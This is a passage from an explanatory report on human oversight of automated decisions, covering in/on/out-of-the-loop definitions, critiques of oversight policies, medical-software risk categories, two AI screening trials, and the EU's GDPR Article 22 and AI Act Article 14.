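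The group presumably left out "out of the loop" because it was listing ways to achieve oversight. "In command" is not a milder version of that category, because it concerns how people use a system rather than each decision the system makes. Suppose a hospital uses an AI evaluator to check a chatbot's medical advice. The managers chose the evaluator, restricted the chatbot to questions about common medicines, and can switch both off on Monday morning. On Sunday night the evaluator passes or blocks every reply with nobody watching. People are out of the loop by the 2012 definitions, yet a human is in command by the 2019 guidelines. Both descriptions are correct, but a patient who reads only the second may assume that far more checking takes place than actually does.

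The meaning of "on the loop" also changed. The operator in *Losing Humanity* could override an attack. Under the 2019 definition, an engineer who wrote an evaluator's prompt and looks at a weekly chart of its scores could count as on the loop even if she cannot stop any individual verdict. However, the expert group also said that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The oversight article of the later AI Act does not use the loop terms.

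The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework*, also first published in 2019, kept "out of the loop" as a legitimate choice. It advises companies to decide how much to involve humans by considering how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a company should have a reason for leaving people out. An online shop's product recommendations, for example, can run without human oversight.

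### One phrase, several loops

Even someone who uses the original definitions has to specify which decision the loop contains. For example, four exam boards could each use an AI evaluator to mark essays and announce that they keep "a human in the loop".

| What people do | Which loop they are in | What happens to one badly marked essay |
|---|---|---|
| An examiner approves each mark before it counts | The single decision | The examiner may notice |
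| A chief examiner looks at the averages and 50 sample essays, then releases 5,000 marks | The batch | It has a 1% chance of being in the sample |
| Examiners grade 2,000 old essays, which developers use to train the evaluator | The training cycle | Nobody looks at it |
| A committee writes the marking scheme and approves the prompt | The design | Nobody looks at it |

Strictly speaking, only the board whose examiner approves every mark has a human in the loop. The other boards' arrangements may still be sensible. A good marking scheme probably prevents more bad marks than a tired examiner catches, but it doesn't correct the mark when the evaluator misreads a student's essay.

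Batches are the hardest case, because a person does approve something before it takes effect. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank does not qualify as a specific group. An operator who selects a formation is choosing among things that exist, whereas selecting a type would mean approving a rule for cases that nobody has seen yet. The chief examiner who releases 5,000 finished marks is closer to the operator who selects a formation, and she could open any of the essays. If she instead approves a rule that all future marks take effect automatically, she has left the loop for those marks.

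A different problem is how little time an operator may have. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report includes two descriptions of the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, an operator certifies each target, which would put her in the loop. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, said that she has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. This would put her on the loop at most.

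A person with two seconds to veto a machine's action is formally on the loop, at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, because the action goes ahead unless she objects. Human Rights Watch would probably treat her as out of the loop in practice. Under the directive, she counts as supervising only if the system lets her step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Somebody checking a chatbot's reply would not have time to read it in two seconds.

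Requiring approval does not solve this by itself. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to an incoming rocket and needs an operator's command to fire, but the command must come almost at once to be useful. The operator is in the loop but has hardly more time to think than the C-RAM operator. A reviewer who must approve 1,200 of an AI evaluator's verdicts in an hour is in much the same position, with three seconds for each.

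A single product can also occupy more than one position. South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry robot for testing on its border with the North in 2010. The robot could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. Many AI evaluators have a similar setting, so a description of a product's place in the loop is of little use unless it includes the settings its user has chosen.

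Machine learning researchers use "human in the loop" differently, to describe a way of training models. In active learning, a common technique, a model picks out the examples it is least sure about, people label them, and the model learns from the labels. The labeller may be a contractor who marks a thousand messages as polite or rude, never finds out what the finished system does, and has no role in overseeing it. A company that trained its evaluator this way can truthfully advertise a human in the loop, but its customers will probably assume that a person oversees the evaluator's judgments.

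### Green's objection: people cannot do the job

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green's objection, which clearer definitions would not resolve, is that all of them rely on an untested assumption. They let a government use a risky algorithm if a person oversees it, but this protects the public only if that person can recognise the algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding worse ones.

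According to Green, research suggests that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms effectively. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and can introduce their own biases through their overrides. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning does not reliably help and may make people trust it more. Requiring an official to oversee the algorithm still makes it look safe enough to adopt. When it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official for failing to catch the error.

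A 2016 court case illustrates the worry. Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge, when sentencing him, had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The company treated the program's method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could examine it. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores with certain warnings, partly because a score would not determine the sentence and judges would keep their discretion.

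Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

Green's claim about human ability is the weaker half of his argument, because the evidence is mixed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though they did not know about the fault. They also had the caller's account and other records, so they could form a view without the score. Someone who sees only an AI evaluator's verdict and its stated reasons has no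 such independent information. Still, the study is the kind of evidence Green wants an agency to produce before it relies on human oversight.

### Crootof, Kaminski and Price: which job?

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers who worry about a machine's weaknesses tend to add a person, on the theory that people are better at some things and machines at others. Lawmakers then expect the combination to have the strengths of both, a mistake the professors call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering formula, "men are better at, machines are better at". The combination can instead have new weaknesses, such as awkward handovers, a bored reviewer or a badly designed screen.

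They also ask what the person is for, and find nine possible roles. The examples from exam marking in the table are invented.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | Notices that the evaluator took an ironic essay literally |
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails | Marks by hand when the evaluator breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Writes an explanation of the mark |
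| Dignitary | Respect the people whom the decision affects | Reads the essay because a student deserves a human reader |
| Accountability | Take responsibility or blame | Signs the mark and answers the appeal |
| Stand-in | Represent human involvement or human values | Lets the board show that a person took part |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds the results for a day |
| Warm body | Keep people in work | Preserves an examiner's job |
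| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Tells students how the marking works |

Rules seldom specify which of these roles the person should fill, and the roles have different requirements. Correcting errors takes time, expertise and access to the essay. A person held accountable for a decision needs authority over it, or she will be blamed for something she could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. If a rule requires only that a person be present, a company can satisfy it with a reviewer who has no time to correct errors but is the obvious person to blame for them. The three authors want lawmakers to choose the role deliberately and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the reviewer's workload, training and tools.

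Their list also limits Green's argument. Suppose experiments showed that having examiners approve an AI evaluator's marks does not make the marks more accurate. This would remove the corrective reason for having examiners, but a student might still reasonably want a person to read an essay that affects her future. The board could keep the examiners for that reason, but could no longer present them as a safeguard against wrong marks.

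### Why the distinction is still worth keeping

Both critiques are aimed at the belief that a person's presence makes a system safe, and the three positions still differ even if that belief is wrong. Suppose an evaluator wrongly clears a harmful medical reply while the reviewer is asleep. If she is in the loop, the patient does not receive the reply until she approves it. If she is on the loop, the patient receives it because she did not object. If humans are out of the loop, there is no reviewer, and the patient receives it without anyone having had a chance to object. An outsider can find out which arrangement a company has by leaving the review queue unattended for an hour and seeing what happens, but there is no such simple check for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

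Crootof, Kaminski and Price also keep the term. They reserve "human in the loop" for an individual involved in one particular decision made together with an algorithm, which excludes the labeller, the committee and the manager in command. The loop terms also help outsiders notice when authority shifts. The change in US targeting doctrine from humans who initiate actions to humans who monitor them would be much harder to spot if both documents had referred only to "human oversight".

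The phrase is most useful as part of a fuller description. An exam board might state that an examiner must approve each mark before it counts, and that her task is to catch wrong marks. It might add that she has ten minutes and reads the essay before she sees the evaluator's mark, and that the chief examiner answers appeals. This description specifies her place in the loop as well as the time, information and role that the critics find missing. Whether every essay deserves ten minutes of an examiner's time depends on how much harm a wrong mark does, which the loop categories don't measure.

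## 2014 onward: risk categories for medical software

The medical-software categories are the first of the four schemes to grade the harm of a wrong verdict. The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), which regulators usually cite as N12, sorts programs by how people use the output and how ill the patient is.

N12 covers software that has a medical purpose on its own, such as a phone app that examines a photograph of a mole. It excludes code that controls a pump or a pacemaker. The IMDRF wanted to give manufacturers and regulators in different countries a shared vocabulary, and stated that the categories were not a regulatory classification.

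### The nine cells

The columns of the N12 table give the *significance of information*, which is how directly the software's output leads to a medical action.

- *Treat or diagnose*: someone will use the output to act immediately or soon. This covers therapy through a connected device or medicine, as well as diagnosing, screening for or detecting a disease.
- *Drive clinical management*: the output guides the next test or treatment. The software may aid a diagnosis, support the safe use of a medicine, sort patients by urgency or pick up early signs of disease.
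- *Inform clinical management*: the output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. The software lists options or brings information together.

The rows give the state of the patient's condition.

- *Critical*: accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline, or to limit a threat to public health. The patients may be fragile, treatment may be major, and the users are trained specialists.
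- *Serious*: accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely treatment matters for preventing irreversible harm. The disease progresses moderately and is often curable, and there is normally time to notice a wrong recommendation.
- *Non-serious*: accuracy is important but not critical. The condition changes slowly and predictably, and treatment is minor and usually non-invasive.

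| State of the condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (very high) | III (high) | II (medium) |
| Serious | III (high) | II (medium) | I (low) |
| Non-serious | II (medium) | I (low) | I (low) |

The words in brackets are the IMDRF's terms for the impact on patients or public health. The IMDRF gives no formula, but the table follows one:

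$$\text{category} = \max(1,\; s + c - 2)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for inform, 2 for drive and 3 for treat or diagnose, and $c$ is 1, 2 or 3 for a non-serious, serious or critical condition. One step along either axis therefore changes the category by one, except in the bottom right corner, because category I is the lowest. Software that diagnoses a serious condition is in the same category as software that drives the care of a critical one. This equal spacing is a convention, and a regulator who thought a missed stroke was far worse than a missed sleep disorder could reasonably space the rows differently.

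Under a note in N12, a serious condition counts as critical if lay people will use the software without support from specialised professionals. For example, the IMDRF assigns category II to software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat. The same software would be in category III if a company sold it to patients who had nobody to consult.

The note depends heavily on what "support" means. One of the IMDRF's category II examples is software that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients, who will often use it alone. The category is right only if a clinic supports them in some way, and the example doesn't specify what support would be enough.

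### One stroke program in three roles

Category IV includes software that analyses brain images after an acute stroke. The doctor has to know quickly whether the stroke came from a blocked vessel or from bleeding, because a drug that dissolves clots can save the brain in the first case and make the bleeding worse in the second.

The same program could also do less. In the table below, the first role is the IMDRF's example and the other two are invented.

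| What the manufacturer intends | Significance | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The program identifies the kind of stroke, and the doctor chooses the treatment on that basis | Diagnose | IV |
| The program moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list, and she makes the diagnosis | Drive | III |
| The program adds measurements to the patient's file for a case review the following week | Inform | II |

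The program could have the same code, training images and error rate in every row. Its category falls because its output has less influence on what happens next. In a similar pair of examples, N12 puts software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant in category IV and software that supplements the other information a clinician uses for that diagnosis in category III.

An example of the second role is ContaCT, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in February 2018. The software analyses brain scans and alerts a specialist to a possible blockage in a large blood vessel. A radiologist still reads the scan as usual in parallel, so the alert can lead to earlier treatment without replacing the radiologist.

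The category rests on the manufacturer's statement of intended use, so it may not match how the software is actually used. For example, a tired junior doctor with no radiologist in the building may treat an urgent flag as a diagnosis. N12 somewhat limits how far a manufacturer can understate the category. A product meant for several conditions takes the highest category that applies, and a manufacturer that changes the intended use must recategorize the product. A program also keeps its own category when it is a module in a larger system.

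That last principle could matter for an AI evaluator that checks a chatbot's medical advice, if the evaluator counts as a medical device. IMDRF excludes software that analyses a laboratory's quality-control data to find errors in its instruments. An evaluator that only fills in a monthly quality report is much like that software, but one that decides which replies reach a patient is harder to exclude because its verdict affects advice the patient may act on.

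### What the category leaves out

IMDRF lists many other factors that make software safer or more dangerous, including how transparent its methods are, how much the user relies on it, how good the clinical evidence is and whether the user can detect a wrong output. Manufacturers are supposed to address all of them, but these factors affect the category only to the extent that the two axes capture them.

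A program's risk category describes what is at stake if the software is wrong. The manufacturer has to establish separately how often it is wrong and who would notice. Suppose one stroke program outlines the suspected bleeding on the scan and displays a confidence score, while another prints only the word "bleed". A doctor has a real chance of catching a mistake by the first, but both programs are in category IV, and so is a third that is wrong twice as often as either of them.

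The user's ability to detect errors affects the risk category indirectly, through the rows. A serious condition ranks below a critical one partly because it progresses more slowly, which gives the user time to notice a bad recommendation. The IMDRF therefore considers how much time the disease allows, but not whether the software displays information that would help the user check the recommendation.

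The categories can reasonably leave out how much users rely on the software and whether they catch its errors. Regulators can read a product's intended use from its documents before anyone has used it, whereas reliance and error detection depend on the hospital, the shift and the person. A category that changed with every redesign of the screen would be of little use for planning. As a result, nobody can tell from the category how much of a judgment it is safe to delegate.

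### Four degrees of autonomy

The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, supplements the older document and covers a wider range of software, including programs inside hardware. It lists many features for manufacturers to describe, including the degree of autonomy. The right-hand column below adds the nearest loop category.

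| Degree of autonomy | What happens to the output | Nearest loop category |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | The user considers it when making a decision | In the loop |
| Supervised | It can take effect without approval, but a user supervises and can intervene or stop the device | On the loop |
| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a user for some results only | Out of the loop for those results, in it for the rest |
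| Autonomous | It affects the next clinical action or decision without a user intervening | Out of the loop |

The three loop positions do not include a separate one for conditional autonomy. IMDRF illustrates conditional autonomy with software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The clinician reviews every result the software classifies as abnormal, which may not include every abnormal result.

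N81 works through a longer example, in which software searches health records for adults with prediabetes and shows a clinician only the patients who score above a threshold. Suppose a health service runs it on 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 have prediabetes, and it detects 85% of them. The clinicians will order further tests for the flagged patients and can find out which were false alarms, but the 300 patients the software missed never appear on their screens. A program that screens AI agents' transcripts has the same weakness.

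The working group acknowledges this possible harm but considers the overall risk fairly low. Prediabetes develops slowly, a missed patient will probably have other blood tests, and the clinician's normal routine gives her other chances to notice. None of that would apply if the same kind of filter sorted scans from patients with a suspected stroke. The degree of autonomy would be the same in both cases, so it and the N12 categories cannot replace each other.

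The IMDRF did not combine the two into a new classification. N81 leaves classification to each country's law and does not prescribe a single correct category for any device. Its example of prediabetes software shows why manufacturers might want more help. The heading describes the software as a "primary diagnostic", but the sample statement of intended use describes its output as a recommendation for further testing. The first description belongs in the "treat or diagnose" column of N12 and the second under "drive". If prediabetes is a non-serious condition, the software falls in category II under the first description and category I under the second.

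N81 also gives two pieces of advice on risk that are useful well beyond medicine. The first is to assign the category before adding any safeguards, so a manufacturer should not get a lower category by adding a warning or a second check later. But the manufacturer can get one by describing the software from the start as an aid to a doctor, even though the doctor's check might be the same in both cases. The IMDRF does not draw a firm line between a safeguard and an intended use.

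IMDRF's second piece of advice is to set the probability of software failure to 1. Risk normally combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, but there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the likelihood that software will fail. The developer instead assumes that the output is wrong, then considers what would happen to the patient and what else might prevent the harm. One example compares two pain-relief programs, the first supplementing medication for cancer patients and the second treating people with osteoarthritis who cannot take other pain relief. IMDRF suggests that the second program's risk could be considered higher, even though the two do almost the same thing, because its patients have no alternative if it fails.

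### The 2026 draft on human oversight

The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93), dated 7 April 2026, is a draft for manufacturers of medical devices that use AI. The forum's management committee approved a 90-day public consultation in March (IMDRF 2026, outcome statement).

The draft describes human oversight as essential throughout a device's life. Much of this oversight is separate from the review of individual outputs. Clinicians help to choose the features that a model uses, label the data and look for bias. After release, people watch for falling performance and unexpected failures. The draft also calls on designers to consider whether users can interpret an output, override or reverse a recommendation, and interrupt the automation. It recommends testing with representative users.

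The section on risk covers the failures of oversight more openly, listing automation bias, the opposite error of dismissing good advice, alert fatigue, the gradual loss of clinical knowledge and *verification fatigue*, in which people tire of checking. IMDRF warns that such risks may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. The laboratory experiments on automation, in which the machine failed several times in one afternoon, have a similar problem.

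The oversight section does not connect these risks to the four degrees of autonomy or specify how much checking each degree needs. A manufacturer could follow all of its advice and still not know whether a clinician should see the scans the software labels normal.

### How far regulators have adopted the documents

Of the 14 authorities in an adoption report by IMDRF (2026), dated 1 September, eight report that they have implemented N12, including the EU, China and Australia. The other six, including the US, Japan and the UK, report partial implementation. The report lists six authorities as having implemented N81, including the US, the EU and Japan, and lists Russia and Argentina as not having implemented it. N93 is not yet among the final documents.

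The authorities assess themselves, so these figures are only a rough guide. In the previous year's report by IMDRF (2025), the US said it had fully implemented N12, and neither edition explains the change. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces the nine-cell table. But it adds that the FDA's guidance based on a related IMDRF document does not change what the agency expects from companies, so a regulator can evidently use the IMDRF's terms and still decide cases by other rules.

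### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation has its own risk classes, which rise from I through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 assigns software to them. A program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if changes in the vital signs it monitors could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

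The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national regulators, has published guidance that matches Rule 11 to the N12 table.

| State of the condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

This table makes far fewer distinctions at the low-risk end than N12 does. Three cells that share the IMDRF's lowest category are in class IIa. This is expensive for manufacturers, who can generally certify class I software themselves but need an outside assessment for class IIa. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the requirement for an outside assessment to decide which medical AI is high-risk.

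The guidance is also more lenient than a literal reading of the rule, which has no criterion for how much the software contributes to a decision. Stroke software that only informs a doctor still informs a decision that could kill the patient, so a strict reader might put it in class III instead of IIa. The guidance does not bind the courts. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including to Rule 11.

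### The American test of independent review

One of the factors that N12 leaves out is decisive in American law. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded certain software from the definition of a medical device, including some programs that support clinical decisions. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. If decision support software meets the terms of the exclusion, the FDA does not regulate it as a device, and lawyers call it "non-device" decision support (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

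A program must meet four conditions. First, it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test. Second, it must display or analyse medical information. Third, its recommendations must be for health professionals. Fourth, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (statute quoted in FDA, 2026). Under this last condition, the manufacturer also must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient.

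A program that suggests a lower dose of a medicine may escape regulation as a device if it shows the patient's kidney results, the guideline it applied and the evidence behind that guideline. A doctor can then follow the reasoning and reject it. If the program shows only the dose, the doctor has to trust it or work out the dose herself, and the program will be regulated as a device. Software that analyzes stroke images fails the first condition however well it explains its results, and a chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third.

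The FDA's January guidance relaxes one part of the test by more explicitly permitting software that gives a single recommendation, according to the consultancy Hardian Health in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is roughly a move from level 3, where the person still sees the alternatives, to level 4. The agency seems to accept that a doctor can review one recommendation properly if she can see what it is based on.

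However, the National Law Review notes that the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. The article adds that the guidance still contains a passage, possibly left in by mistake, that rules out software for urgent decisions on different grounds. A manufacturer of emergency room software therefore can't be sure that a good explanation will be enough.

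The test is better than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it covers what that person can see and how much time they have. But it is based on what the manufacturer intends and the design permits. A doctor with forty patients to see may still accept every recommended dose without opening the explanation. Green's objection applies here too, because a real opportunity to review a recommendation is not evidence that people use it.

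### A trial of diagnosis without a doctor

Two large trials tested medical software at different points on the autonomy scale. The first, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), tested IDx-DR, a system that delivers its own diagnosis, on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Many people with diabetes don't have their eyes checked for it.

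Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. The system then either referred the patient to an eye specialist or advised another test in 12 months, without a doctor interpreting the images. For comparison, professional photographers took a separate, more detailed set of images of each patient, and an independent centre in Wisconsin graded them.

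The system could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Among the 819 patients with complete data, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both rates were above the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%, though the uncertainty interval for the detection rate went down to 81.8%. The company that made the system, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial.

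The effect of these rates in a clinic depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have it. The system refers 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 of the 900 healthy patients. Almost half of the 171 people it refers therefore do not have the disease, but the specialist will discover this. The 13 missed patients are among the 829 who hear that they can wait a year.

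The trial could count such misses because every patient had the second set of images, including those the system cleared. This makes the trial strong evidence about the accuracy of a fully delegated verdict. An ordinary clinic has no second set, so it cannot learn its miss rate from the referrals. The trial had no comparison group of patients whom doctors examined in the usual way, so it did not establish whether the system was better or worse than current care, or whether it saved anyone's sight.

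Wolf and colleagues (2024) later ran a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI eye examination on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. A machine that misses one case in eight may therefore still find more disease than referral to a specialist, because most referred patients don't go.

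The FDA authorised IDx-DR, a retinal system, in April 2018 and placed it in class II, the middle of three US classes. ContaCT, a stroke system that only alerts a specialist, is in the same class. Under N12, IDx-DR makes a diagnosis while ContaCT drives the next step, but the US classes do not reflect this distinction. Abràmoff has also argued that the maker of an autonomous system should accept liability for its errors, since no doctor has made the judgment.

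### A trial of how many people should look

The Swedish MASAI trial delegated a different decision to an AI system, namely how many radiologists should read a screening mammogram. In Sweden, two normally read each one. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to a new one, in which the AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

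Early reports from the trial covered the cancers found at screening and how much work was saved. The most important measure took longer because cancers missed at screening are found only later. For this measure, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

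| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With AI it was $338/(338 + 82) = 80.5\%$. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and screening correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

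The trial was designed mainly to rule out a substantial increase in interval cancers. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the preset limit of 20% higher, so the researchers could conclude that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women, in which case the higher sensitivity overstates the benefit.

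MASAI randomly assigned women to the two procedures, so it is better evidence than the retinopathy trial about what happens when a health service changes its practice. But the new procedure both removed the second reader for most scans and gave the remaining reader a score and sometimes marks to look at. The trial measured only the combined effect of these changes, though the marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers and the loss of a second reader may have led them to miss some.

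A radiologist still read every scan, so a low AI score never cleared a woman by itself. The score determined how much human attention each scan received. The trial therefore supports using a machine's score to decide which scans get a second opinion, at least with this system and these radiologists. It did not test leaving the low-scoring scans unread. Under N12, that step would also change the software's role from driving a decision to making a diagnosis, which would move it from category III to category IV.

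## 2018 onward: human oversight in European law

The radiologists in the MASAI trial read every scan themselves, but elsewhere a person may look at a machine's score and almost always follow it. In 2023 the European Union's highest court had to rule on whether such a score already counts as a decision before the person acts on it.

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law, gives the example of a website that automatically refuses a credit application.

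An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she can demand that a human intervene, give her view and contest the result. According to the recital, such decisions should not concern children. This might be a problem for an exam board, although recitals guide the reading of a law and are not binding by themselves.

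### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the estimates to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. The company told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

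The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

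The judges were worried about a gap in protection. Someone subject to an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank didn't have it to give her. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

After the judgment, SCHUFA's defence that it only produced a score is a weak one for a company that sells an AI evaluator for scoring people. The company might well want to use it, since in the stages model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens a score belongs to the analysis stage and somebody else still has to choose. But the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that only generate a score. If a university nearly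 always adopts the marks that a company's evaluator gives to exam essays, the company may be making decisions about the students, even though the university awards the grades. The CJEU had already ruled in 2017, in a case about a trainee accountant, that exam answers are personal data.

Article 22 is less relevant to most AI evaluation, because a judgment about which of two chatbot replies is better usually concerns no particular person and does not affect whether anyone gets a loan or a university place.

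The CJEU did not specify how heavily a recipient must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. How often the outcome matches the score can be a misleading measure of reliance. If examiners give the evaluator's mark to 95 essays out of 100, they may be copying it, or they may have read each essay carefully and reached the same mark because the evaluator is good. The university could find out by having examiners write down a mark before they see the evaluator's and counting how often they then change it. Banks could hardly do this with credit scores, because a loan officer has no comparable way to form her own estimate.

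### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out how companies must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act subjects to strict duties because of their purpose or the product they belong to. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs.

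Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An evaluator that gave its overseers only a number, without access to the essay it had scored, would probably not meet this requirement.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as examiners who approve marks in bulk. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data.

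Under paragraph 3, the oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation using it, to carry out. The Act has no scale of autonomy like Sheridan's levels or the IMDRF's four degrees, so two providers could reach different conclusions about the same evaluator, as two designers could when using the model from 2000.

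Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The exam-marking examples in the table are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for an examiner |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the evaluator is unreliable on very short essays, and notices when average marks suddenly rise |
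| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen or her training reminds her that she may accept marks too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "confidence 80%" refers to the exact mark or to the grade |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can mark an essay herself, or change a mark the evaluator has given |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt marking without losing finished work |

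The paragraph does not oblige her to use these abilities on every essay or require her approval before a mark takes effect. The power to "reverse" an output suggests that the output may already have had effects. An exam board could let all marks count automatically and have examiners monitor them and correct mistakes, which would put the examiners on the loop at best. Whether that satisfies paragraph 3 would depend on the risks.

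Only paragraph 5 requires approval case by case. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a border gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph, because the gate only checks that she is who she claims to be.

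If two checkers each wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm one in a hundred. But two officers who look at the same blurred image of two similar faces are likely to make the same mistake, so the figure would be higher. The word "separately" may be meant to prevent this, but the paragraph does not specify whether the second officer may know the first one's answer. It also lets EU or national law waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of the most harm.

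Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers some of what Crootof, Kaminski and Price found missing from rules that only require a human, but it sets no limit on workload. An exam board that gave experienced examiners 20 seconds per essay would have to argue that this was enough time to count as necessary support.

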